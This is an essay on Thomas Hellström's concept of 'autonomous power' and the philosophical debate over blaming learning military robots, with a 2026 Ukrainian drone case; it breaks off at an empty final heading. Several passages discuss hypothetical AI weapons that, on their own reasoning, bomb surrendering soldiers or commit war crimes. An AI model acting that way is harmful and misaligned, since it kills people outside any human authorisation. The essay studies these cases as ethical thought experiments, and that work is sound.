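# Thomas Hellström's "On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots" and the concept of autonomous power

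## Who is to blame for a learning machine? The question from 2004 to 2007

Thomas Hellström's *On the moral responsibility of military robots* is a paper about when people will blame a robot for what it does in war. Hellström, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that people's tendency to hold a robot responsible grows with its "autonomous power", roughly how much it can do and decide on its own, and that the ability to learn would matter most. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the paper online on 9 September 2012 and in print in its 2013 volume, so citations give both years.

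Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), each argued that a machine could do serious harm for which no person deserves the blame. Hellström later took up this problem, but he mostly asked whom people will blame rather than who deserves it. The two answers can differ, since people may well blame a robot that does not deserve it.

### Cause, control and blame

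Being causally responsible for something means having brought it about, while being morally responsible for it means deserving praise or blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion. That person caused the explosion, but may not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it. Very young children also cause harm, but people generally do not consider them morally responsible at all.

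On most accounts, a cause must have control to deserve blame. For Matthias, control requires that the agent know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely among real alternatives. Philosophers dispute the second requirement. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides by himself to do something that a hidden onlooker would have made him do if he had wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Matthias leaves aside the debate about free will and determinism because a society has to assign responsibility for accidents whatever its outcome. His own cases mostly concern the first requirement, since the people around the machine could not have known what it would do.

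### Machines that learn in use

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer writes an operating manual that describes what the device will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual can predict and therefore control the device, and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the device does something the manual does not describe, it had a flaw, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Common knowledge can also serve as the manual. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns down his house with one is to blame. If the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because people don't expect candles to explode.

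This works well for a program with fixed rules. A programmer writes it, other people can check it, and any error is somebody's mistake. With a learning program, the programmer writes a procedure by which the program adjusts itself in response to examples or results, and much of its behaviour comes from those adjustments. In an artificial neural network, the adjustments change the strengths of connections between many simple units. What the network has learned isn't listed anywhere, and people can find out only by testing it.

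Some networks stop changing when their training ends, but in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and favours those that work, learning can continue while the machine does its job. Matthias gives the example of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should learn to leave idle elevators waiting there, and afterwards it should learn something else. Because it learns by trial and error, it is certain to make some errors, and a programmer could not remove them without also removing the learning.

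A factory manual cannot describe behaviour that a machine later learns from its surroundings. To show the consequence, Matthias compares two vehicles on Mars. A NASA technician steers the first from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to deserve blame. Nobody else deserves it either, and society bears the loss.

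The second vehicle learns. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the ground and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it later sees similar ground, it uses the stored estimate to predict the difficulty, and steers around the spot if that seems better. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the code was correct and that the method was reasonable, since ground that looks similar usually is similar. The decision also drew on images that the vehicle gathered after it landed, which were not part of the original program.

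No one is to blame in either story, but the first vehicle was lost to bad luck, whereas the second, a learning machine, was working as its designers intended. Matthias thinks cases like the second will become more common as programmers gradually hand over control to the machine and its surroundings, and that it would be unjust to keep blaming makers and operators for them. He calls this the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no one can fairly be held responsible because no one had enough control over what it did.

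Two of his footnotes suggest possible objections. In one, he grants that an elevator company could be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the half hour an executive spends stranded on floor 34. In the other, he denies that statistics can fill the gap, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about any one of them. This standard is demanding, since a driver who speeds does not know which trip will end in a crash but still deserves blame for the crash. If knowing the general risk is enough for blame, the gap is much smaller.

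Learning is probably also not the only source of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies can do harm for which no individual is clearly culpable. The Therac-25, a well-known case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), was a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Its software did not learn, but investigators still found it hard to blame any single person because software errors, poor testing and weak follow-up of accident reports had all contributed. Matthias's case is harder because the harm happens even when everyone does their job properly, whereas several people involved with the Therac-25 could have done theirs better.

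He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic. He argues that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that someone could check in full, and that most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. A person also cannot always check the machine's work. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to confirm each diagnosis, the program would be unnecessary. He therefore asks for changes in moral practice and law, without saying what they should be. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said there was still no accepted solution.

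### When the machine is a weapon

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, does not cite Matthias. He writes about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, but his argument applies only when we would want to say that the robot made the decision to kill. Sparrow (2010), in the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, separated this from two simpler cases. When someone steers and fires a Predator drone from a distance, that person does the killing. A robot that merely reacts to its surroundings is like a landmine, however sophisticated its computer, and responsibility lies with the people who designed it, placed it or ordered its use. He thought that no military robot of the time came anywhere near making the decision to kill.

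He imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The bombing does not result from a targeting error or confusion in its orders. The AI has reasons, though none that could justify the act. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

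Sparrow thinks that society cannot write off deaths in war as nobody's fault, as it could the loss of the Mars vehicle. He takes it as a premise of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct in the fighting, that someone must be answerable for each death. Killing people when no one is answerable treats them like vermin, he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. The requirement is also practical, because a war crimes trial needs a defendant. He accepts that war will always involve some accidents for which no one is responsible, but he rules out any weapon whose nature makes this the typical result.

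The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

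The commander is a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells can land off target, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts that the same rule might work for autonomous weapons if they were only unpredictable, but he thinks their autonomy involves more than that. Militaries want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, and if the machine is really choosing, the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it. At some point it stops being fair to hold the commander responsible.

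Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the idea of "really choosing", and he admits that he cannot give a full account of it. He also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for the act. He concedes in a note that this is an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility by helping or by creating the circumstances. His gap therefore differs slightly from the one Matthias described. Matthias's gap arises with the Mars vehicle because no one could predict its behaviour, whether or not it chose anything in a deep sense. For Sparrow, a weapon might be equally unpredictable and still fall under the artillery rule, with its commander to blame.

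Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow expects militaries to drop the requirement because combat will become too fast for human reactions and enemies will attack the communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that to be morally responsible is to be an appropriate object of blame and therefore of punishment, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing the machine. He considers docking a robot's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors, and destroying it. These might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he argues that they are punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that we find morally compelling. Telling a grieving relative that the robot "suffers" because its gears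 need oil would not be enough. If we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this condition. If one did, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it instead of a soldier.

How convincing this is depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow holds that the offender must suffer if punishment is about desert or deterrence, but he admits that suffering may not be necessary if the aim is reform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom punishment or reward would usefully influence. By that standard, a machine that changed its behaviour in response to blame might be responsible even if it felt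 nothing. Hellström later answered Sparrow along similar lines. A common objection to such views is that they can justify blaming people known to be innocent if doing so has good effects.

### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a machine could be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for it, yet not autonomous enough to be responsible itself, as is already the case with child soldiers. Children can make a wide range of decisions, and the officer who sends them into battle does not control what they do there. But they do not understand the full moral meaning of killing, or the connection between a punishment and their crime. This has little to do with reliability. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

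In the interview Sparrow added that even the person who conscripts the children seems to be responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle. This is the least persuasive part of the comparison. Someone who arms children can foresee that some of them will kill people they should not, even if he cannot foresee which people, so it is hard to see why he should be responsible only for recruiting them.

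Sparrow can easily imagine machines becoming as autonomous as child soldiers, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming fully responsible agents. Until they do, an army can either hold the commanding officer responsible, and risk punishing the officer for acts beyond the officer's control, or hold no one responsible, and wrong the people it kills. Because either choice does someone an injustice, he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future. In 2010 Sparrow added that if armies use them anyway, a person must be strictly liable, even without fault, for whatever the weapons do.

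Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, still counts the responsibility gap among the most popular moral arguments against autonomous weapons. One response is to deny that the gap exists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call people who do this "deflationists", in contrast to "fatalists" like Matthias and Sparrow. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes a deflationist view and attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Those who accept the gap can oppose the weapons, as Sparrow did, or reconsider whether the machine itself can be blamed.

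## Hellström's concept of autonomous power, 2010 to 2013

Hellström considered the possibility that people will come to blame military robots themselves. There was little reason to blame most of the robots in use at the time. Of the about 12,000 ground robots in Iraq by the end of 2008, most were unarmed, and soldiers steered them remotely. But a few systems could already fire by themselves, and he expected more. He wanted a way to identify the robots that raise questions of responsibility, and he found the usual term, "autonomous", poorly suited to this.

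### Why a landmine counts as autonomous

Researchers did not agree on what autonomy was. Hellström mentions a meeting in Groningen in 2011 where more than a hundred people from many disciplines discussed the word at length without settling on a definition. He works from a much-cited definition in Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). On their account, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. They wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program, for example, isn't an agent because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and after one run it stays idle until someone starts it again.

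A thermostat passes this test because it senses the temperature and then changes it. Franklin and Graesser noticed this and accepted it. Hellström adds that a landmine also passes, because its trigger senses the surroundings and its explosion destroys the mine, which affects what it will sense in future.

One could object that a mine acts only once, which is hardly acting "over time". One could also object that the agenda belongs to whoever built the mine, but this is weak, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer has built in. Hellström replies to it that nobody can say what an "own agenda" is without using equally human terms, such as free will.

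The landmine is less of a problem for Franklin and Graesser than it may seem, because they wrote that their class of agents was too large to be useful as it stood and expected others to add requirements. They described humans and thermostats as the two extremes of the class. Humans have several senses, many possible actions and complex control, while a thermostat has one or two senses, one action and an "absurdly simple" control structure. Hellström's concept turns a similar comparison into a scale.

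### The definition

Hellström defines autonomous power as "the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform on its own. Actions are the ways the agent can affect the world. Interactions are its awareness of what is going on and its adaptation to it. Decisions refer to the algorithm that controls what it does in different situations. An agent has more autonomous power if the algorithm between its sensors and its actions is more complex. The ability to learn from experience also increases autonomous power, though indirectly. The phrase "on its own" covers autonomy in the ordinary sense, and Hellström deliberately kept it vague.

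A landmine's only action is to explode, and its only input is a trigger with two states. It explodes if and only if something sets off the trigger. It is therefore fully autonomous but has very little autonomous power. Hellström sees the difference between landmines and weapons that decide as one of degree, whereas Sparrow had treated them as different in kind.

Engineers already had ways to describe how much a machine does without help. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which of a system's functions to automate, and how far: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

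Hellström points out that such a scale leaves out the difficulty of the task. Analysing information may be trivial, or it may take experience and a good grasp of the situation. A landmine performs all four functions without help, and so would a robot that had to tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a spade. The two are equally automated, but the robot needs far more autonomous power. According to Hellström, Thomas Sheridan included task complexity in his 1992 analysis of automation, but not in the scale itself.

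### The chart of weapons

Hellström drew a chart with autonomous power on the horizontal axis and lethality on the vertical axis. Lethality is a weapon's physical ability to kill when used as intended, and he suggests thinking of it as the expected number of casualties. Because the definition covers only intended use, a Boeing 767 is not a highly lethal weapon, although it can kill thousands of people. Neither is a kilogram of water, even though its mass is equivalent to the energy of a thousand Nagasaki bombs.

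Traditional weapons are on the left of the chart. Even a crossbow has a little autonomous power, because it carries the arrow to the target without further help. SWORDS, a ground robot that can carry machine guns or rocket launchers, has fairly high lethality but low autonomous power, since a soldier steers it and fires its weapons. Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, can navigate by itself but has low lethality. The robot vacuum cleaner also has low lethality, although Hellström rates the autonomous power of its future versions as high.

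The Tomahawk cruise missile is very lethal and has more autonomous power than most weapons. It compares radar measurements of the terrain with a stored map, and near the target it compares camera images with stored ones. Phalanx and SGR-1 have even more autonomous power. Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since the 1980s, defends against missiles. In its automatic mode, it uses radar to estimate the speed and direction of approaching objects and decides whether to fire. SGR-1 is a fixed sentry gun that Samsung developed for the Korean border zone. It detects people with cameras, lasers and infrared sensors, and can also fire by itself in one of its modes.

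Hellström also included fictional humanoids like the Terminator and R2-D2, whose autonomous power approaches a human's. He thinks even the Terminator is less lethal than Phalanx. This is strange if lethality means expected casualties in intended use, because Phalanx is mainly meant to destroy missiles.

A dotted line on the chart marks an approximate boundary. Robots to the right of it can physically kill, and have enough autonomous power to do so through their own decision algorithms, using information from their surroundings. The vacuum cleaner is outside because it cannot kill, and SWORDS is outside because a soldier decides when to shoot. Hellström thought that some robots outside the boundary also raised moral problems, such as the serious privacy questions around unarmed surveillance drones, but he wanted to concentrate on armed robots that make their own decisions.

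### A drone from 2026 on the same chart

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them, a small aircraft called a Molniya, killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, explains how Ukrainian investigators believe these drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and stored images of the terrain help it stay on course. As it gets close, it picks the final target by itself, such as a propane tank it has been trained to recognise.

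The investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained a small Nvidia computer, and its code showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. This evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw two other wrecked drones with the same kind of computer, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

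The Molniya is a small aircraft with a small charge, so it is far less lethal than a Tomahawk, but it probably has more autonomous power. A Tomahawk looks for one target area that someone has photographed in advance, while the Molniya looks for a kind of object and selects one to attack. That difference seems to be enough to put the Molniya to the right of the dotted line.

It is harder to say whether the drone belongs to the left or right of Phalanx on the chart. The drone flies through a city and interprets video, whereas Phalanx stays on its ship and fires only inside a predefined zone that civilians may not enter. But Phalanx can engage one object after another, while the drone, like a landmine, explodes once. Someone who gives most weight to decisions might rank the drone higher, and someone who counts actions might do the reverse. The definition has no unit and no rule for weighing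 its parts. Hellström meant the chart only as an illustration, and he admits that the concepts are vague, that he placed the weapons by intuition and that the axes are not necessarily linear.

The drone was trained to recognise propane tanks, but none of the reports suggests that it goes on learning after launch. Hellström's definition also includes the ability to learn from experience, but it leaves open whether training that ended before launch counts. The question is important because he thought that learning would matter most for blame.

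The chart also cannot show who or what decided on a particular death. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". If this account is right, the drone did not select the victims either, because its target was a fuel tank. He does not consider blaming the drone. His proposals apply only to people and institutions, with duties for the states that use such weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

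### From power to responsibility

To connect his scale with blame, Hellström needed an account of responsibility. He cites a classical view that being responsible for something consists of causing it and intending it. He also cites Deborah Johnson's claim that machines do not have mental states such as intention and never will, which would mean that no one could ever ascribe moral responsibility to a robot.

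Hellström notes that other scholars disagree with this claim, but he doesn't try to refute it, and he sets aside the question of what responsibility objectively is. He adopts Peter Strawson and Daniel Dennett's view that responsibility depends on the practical norms of a group, which uses it to encourage actions it considers good and suppress those it considers bad. He also adopts Peter Asaro's idea that responsibility comes in degrees, as it does with children. On this account, observers assign responsibility to others in varying degrees, according to norms that may never have been spelled out.

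If so, Johnson could be right about what machines lack, and people could still hold machines responsible. Hellström points out that people already sue companies, punish them and accuse them of immoral behaviour, although a company isn't alive. He grants in a note that this may be a way of holding a company's employees and owners collectively responsible.

Hellström then matches the classical view to his own concept. An agent's ability to affect its surroundings corresponds to causal responsibility, and the degree to which those effects come from an internal decision process corresponds to intention. He adds in a note that treating a decision process as an intention reflects an observer's perspective. From this he draws his main proposition, that our tendency to assign moral responsibility to a robot "increases with its degree of autonomous power". He expects autonomous power to matter more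 than autonomy alone, and cites experiments in which people blamed computers and robots for errors.

Autonomous power corresponds only loosely to causal responsibility, because it is a general capacity and causal responsibility concerns a particular event. A robot can have many skills and still have played no part in a given death. Awareness raises a similar problem. Hellström begins his discussion with Aristotle, who required that a responsible agent know what it is doing. The "interactions" in the definition include awareness of the surroundings, but a robot could follow a person's movements perfectly without understanding why killing that person would be wrong, an understanding that Sparrow's child soldiers also lack.

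Hellström thinks most people would assign no responsibility to a cruise missile, but that this might change if the missile talked to its commander in flight and suggested new target coordinates based on what it had observed on the ground. Such a missile would have more autonomous power, but it would also seem more like a person, and he accepts that people's willingness to blame a robot depends on how human-like it is. The example therefore does not show which of these differences would explain the change.

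### What the chain of command can show

Hellström also draws support from how armies distribute responsibility among people. In a democracy, voters elect politicians, who give tasks to commanders, who give orders to soldiers. A politician has many powerful tools and great freedom to use them, and bears a large responsibility. A commander works within limits, and a soldier under strict orders has little room to decide and so bears little responsibility. Hellström quotes the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that responsibilities grow with rank.

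Today's teleoperated robots are weapons at the end of this chain. But a soldier might one day tell a robot "Cover my back" or "Secure that hill" and leave it to work out how. Hellström expects that people would then assign part of the responsibility to the robot, while the soldier and the commander would remain responsible too. He compares them to parents, who share responsibility with their small children.

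Rank is a poor test of his proposition, because a higher rank brings duties as well as power. A general is supposed to supervise the troops and stop their crimes, so people can blame a general for a massacre that he neither ordered nor took part in. This blame comes from the general's office, and a robot has no office unless someone gives it one. Hellström acknowledges that his approach blurs moral responsibility with the responsibilities that come from tasks, roles and law, but the chain of command is mainly about tasks and roles. An officer who makes a platoon "responsible" for a hill assigns it a task without determining whether anyone will deserve blame afterwards.

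The definition also doesn't fit the chain well. Autonomous power is what an agent can do on its own, and a politician can do very little in a war without other people. Strict orders limit what a soldier is allowed to do but leave him able to do as much as before. Hellström could reply that permission to decide is part of acting on one's own, but then an army could change a robot's autonomous power by changing its orders, without altering the machine.

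Most of the people in the chain are also adults whom everyone already considers fit for blame. Comparing them may help explain how blame divides among such people, but it can't show that people would start to blame a robot if it became more capable. Child soldiers are a closer comparison, and they count somewhat against Hellström's argument. A child with a rifle can do much of what an adult soldier can, yet, as Hellström notes, many people see child soldiers who commit war crimes as victims, partly because of their moral development.

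### Being responsible and seeming responsible

In slides for a 2010 lecture, Hellström had put his idea more strongly: "A robot's moral responsibility is given by its autonomous power." Read literally, this is a claim about what makes a robot responsible, and it could be true of a robot that nobody blamed. The paper's proposition is only about our tendency to assign responsibility. Hellström was similarly careful in a popular article, *What is right and wrong for war robots?* (2012), where he wrote that a robot that learns from experience may well "be seen as" morally responsible to some extent.

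In the paper, Hellström says that being inclined to assign responsibility to robots does not mean we are justified in doing so. He shares the worry that people will blame robots to escape blame themselves. One reason he gives for studying this inclination to assign responsibility is that designers could use the results to control it where it is unwanted.

This caution is hard to combine with his view of responsibility. If responsibility is just something people assign, it is unclear how they could assign it wrongly. He could answer that a group's norms rule out some assignments, such as blaming a scapegoat. But he would then have to say which norms apply to robots, and he does not. The 2010 claim does not have this problem, but it needs an argument that being capable is enough to deserve blame, and the paper does not contain one.

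The paper is also inconsistent about where responsibility begins. Hellström writes that it makes no sense to talk about responsibility at all for robots to the left of the dotted line, while robots to the right "may to some extent be viewed as morally responsible". Phalanx and SGR-1 seem to belong on the right, since they detect, identify and fire as a result of their own decision processes. Yet he later writes that such robots probably need much higher levels of "both autonomy and power" before anyone regards them as even partly responsible. Phalanx could gain power, but it is not clear how it could become more autonomous. In automatic mode it already fires without an operator, and by Hellström's reasoning even a landmine is fully autonomous.

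The two statements are consistent if the dotted line marks where questions about a robot's responsibility begin to make sense, and people start to blame robots only somewhere further to the right. But then the chart does not show where blame starts. Under the proposition, blame rises with autonomous power, but the level at which it begins is unspecified. The proposition would therefore not be refuted even if nobody ever blamed a Phalanx or a Molniya, because Hellström could say that neither had enough autonomous power yet. A proper test would have to compare robots that differ in autonomous power and that people already blame at least a little.

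## Hellström's answer to Sparrow and the replies to it, 2012 to 2026

Sparrow had concluded that armies should not deploy weapons that learn and choose, because no one could fairly be blamed for what they did. In 2012, Hellström thought this might be reasonable, but he suggested two ways around it. It might become fair to blame robots that learn, or a society might accept the harm they do because the technology is useful, as it accepts road deaths.

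### Blame as correction

Hellström agrees with Matthias that a robot's learning makes it harder to blame developers and users, but adds that it also makes it more reasonable to blame the robot. If praise and blame change the robot's behaviour, it may make sense to "punish" the robot, which may even meet Aristotle's requirement that a responsible agent be worthy of praise or blame. He notes that engineers already use a basic form of such learning, reinforcement learning, inspired by a model of how humans and animals learn.

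Hellström's answer drops Sparrow's condition that a robot must suffer for its punishment to count. It treats punishment as a way of correcting behaviour, so the robot only has to respond to it. But blame can be useful without being deserved. A spam filter changes when its user marks a message as junk, and a dog learns from scolding, yet few people would call either morally responsible.

Hellström himself seems to have wanted more than to correct robots. In his popular article of 2012 he tells a story, which he calls a "free fantasy", about a military robot that commits a war crime. The court examines the robot's memory and finds that it had repeatedly witnessed massacres of humans and robots it was supposed to protect. The court treats this as a mitigating factor, spares the robot permanent shutdown and sends it to work as a cleaner in the basement of the city library. A court that only wanted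 to correct the robot would retrain it and would have no use for mitigating factors, which matter only in deciding what the robot deserves.

St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory object in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* that a robot does not care what happens to it. They compare it to a man, John, who knows right from wrong but is incapable of caring about anything. Punishment might change John's behaviour, but he would be indifferent to it, and other people would have reason to worry about him even if he had always behaved well. They also point out that if engineers update every copy of a robot after one does something wrong, they are in effect blaming the other copies for what they would have done. Updating them is sensible maintenance, but it looks more like a product recall than punishment.

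The philosopher Zac Cogley defends punishing robots at much greater length in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He argues that robots that work among people will sometimes make mistakes and need to learn from criticism, because fixed rules cannot cover every situation. He therefore imagines robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious it was, and that makes the robot revise its judgement of such actions. This state need not feel unpleasant. Cogley then supposes that Sparrow's aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers because other enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and attacked. Disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation could teach other robots and show the enemy that their lives count. Sparrow had said that there would be little point in sending a punishable robot to war instead of a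 soldier. Cogley disagrees, because this robot feels no pain and its destruction would matter much less than a soldier's death.

Cogley writes that, to his knowledge, no one had answered Sparrow by treating robots as both responsible and fit for punishment. Hellström had done so in a few sentences in 2012, but Cogley's bibliography does not list him. Cogley also concedes that engineers could build robots that revise their judgements as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. Correcting such robots would not require punishment, so the main reason left to punish them would be what the punishment communicates to people.

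### Blaming a robot that may not deserve it

*The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024) focuses on this kind of communication and does not cite Hellström either. It separates the question of whether it makes sense to blame an AI system from whether the system is blameworthy, and mostly discusses the first. One of its examples is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, people can protest, show solidarity with victims and start a conversation about what was wrong. They can do this even if the car understands none of it, just as they can condemn slaveholders who died long ago.

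Altehenger and Menges also think that blame could correct AI systems that can learn from it. Such a system might respond better than a person, because it would not give in to temptation or blame someone else. They conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems, but that other reasons may outweigh it, such as the danger that a guilty company will escape attention. Their argument supports Hellström's suggestion but makes learning less important than he thought, since people can protest just as well against a machine that never learns.

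Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, makes the stronger claim that some robots could actually be responsible. She starts from how people treat each other. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises, but it is not what made breaking the promise wrong. Other people can see whether he keeps his promises but not why. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of praise and blame track only whether someone can reliably behave according to moral norms, and that a robot with this ability would qualify as responsible.

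Her view helps Hellström less than it may seem. People must be sensitive to blame to acquire this ability, but on her account robots need not be, because engineers could build the ability into them. She also accepts that it might never be appropriate to actively blame a responsible robot. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that makes someone responsible. If the same is true of robots, a weapon that regularly killed prisoners would not be responsible, even though this is the weapon for which people would most want someone to blame.

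The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), doubt that any engineered robot could be responsible, even one that was conscious, had emotions and could reflect on its values. Their argument relies on a story by Alfred Mele about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above everything else, while Beth has a more varied life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. The two women are now alike in every relevant way, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because of how Beth came to have her values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that programming a robot's values is more like brainwashing than like growing up.

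They do not think learning changes this. A robot needs some goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, it tries to maximise a reward that engineers define. The robot cannot get rid of this goal, which guides everything it learns. If they are right, a robot could surprise its makers and respond to blame, as Hellström imagined, without deserving it.

But people also begin life with drives they did not choose and cannot drop, such as hunger, and these influence what they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of process that formed someone's character, and that being formed by outside influences is not enough to remove it. Yet they say the process need not involve another agent, so it is hard to see why programming would remove responsibility and evolution would not.

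### The retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adopts Hellström's definition of autonomous power but reaches a different conclusion about blame. He writes about everyday robots such as self-driving cars rather than weapons. He thinks that greater autonomous power weakens the connection between a harm and the people who built the machine, but that the robot still lacks the moral capacities needed to deserve blame. In his view, the law can deal with compensation, for example by making someone pay regardless of fault or by setting up insurance funds, but punishment is a harder problem. Danaher argues that people want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, not mainly to deter or reform them. When a robot does harm, people will look for someone to punish, but there may be no one who deserves it, a problem he calls the retribution gap.

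Danaher and Hellström both expect people to put some of the blame on robots. But if Danaher is right about why people punish, correcting a robot would leave them dissatisfied even if the correction worked perfectly. They might then turn on a programmer or manufacturer who had done nothing wrong.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that people should resist this desire. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld argues that anger evolved because punishment had useful consequences, so the feeling that punishment is right whatever its consequences is poor evidence that it is right. On this view, people should try to control that feeling as they would an unconscious bias. A philosopher could accept all this and still defend retribution on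 other grounds. The argument nevertheless supports Hellström's warning that a tendency to blame robots does not justify blaming them. Kraaijeveld does not discuss that warning, and cites Hellström only as a source on military robots.

### Accepting the risk, as with traffic

In his other answer to Sparrow, which does not require anyone to blame the robot, Hellström suggests that a society could in principle treat unpredictable but useful war robots as it treats traffic, and share the responsibility for what they do. Traffic kills people through accidents and pollution, but people rarely hold anyone responsible for choosing a speed limit or for balancing safety against cost when building a road. They accept these deaths because they think the advantages of traffic outweigh them.

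If sharing responsibility means that no one has to answer for a death, it leads to the result Sparrow objected to. The comparison with traffic also leaves out civilians on the enemy side. People who live with traffic mostly benefit from it and can vote on the rules, but those civilians have no say in whether the robots are worth the risk.

In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that such a risk can still be fair. They treat robots like other engineered systems. If a bridge meets the required safety standard and then collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, no one is to blame for the deaths. A similar standard for robots might allow a small number of mistaken killings. But they acknowledge that enemy civilians, unlike people who cross a bridge, do not choose the risk. To illustrate this, they imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads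 can drive. The Rats, Badgers and Moles gain nothing from the cars and never agreed to the danger, so someone is to blame every time a car hits one of them.

Simpson and Müller answer that enemy civilians could benefit from robots if the alternative is a war between human soldiers. A dam might burst, but the villagers below it are still better off if floods would otherwise have killed more of them. They also consider how a policy spreads the risk. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. A policy could reduce the expected deaths to 11 by making 19 million people much safer while raising the risk for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000, but that would be unfair to the million. A policy that removed the risk for half the population and halved it for the other half would leave 10 expected deaths and make no one worse off. Simpson and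 Müller think robots could be like this second policy, removing the risk for the soldiers they replace and reducing it for enemy civilians.

They therefore require that robots endanger civilians less than human soldiers would, and as little as the technology allows. Hellström's comparison needs conditions like these because he asks only whether the advantages are big enough that "we" accept the disadvantages. But the conditions are based on the assumption that the war would have happened anyway. A government that can fight without risking its soldiers may go to war more readily, and the civilians it attacks would then be in more danger than if the robots did not exist.

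In the Gradient essay, Cogley imagines a battalion of human soldiers whose better training makes them safer for civilians than earlier troops. If one of them commits a war crime, the lower overall risk does not determine whether that soldier deserves blame. Cogley thinks accepting a reasonable risk is enough for weapons like Phalanx, but not for robots that make moral choices. The traffic comparison therefore works best for weapons that do not fully raise Sparrow's problem.

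### The people who switch the weapon on

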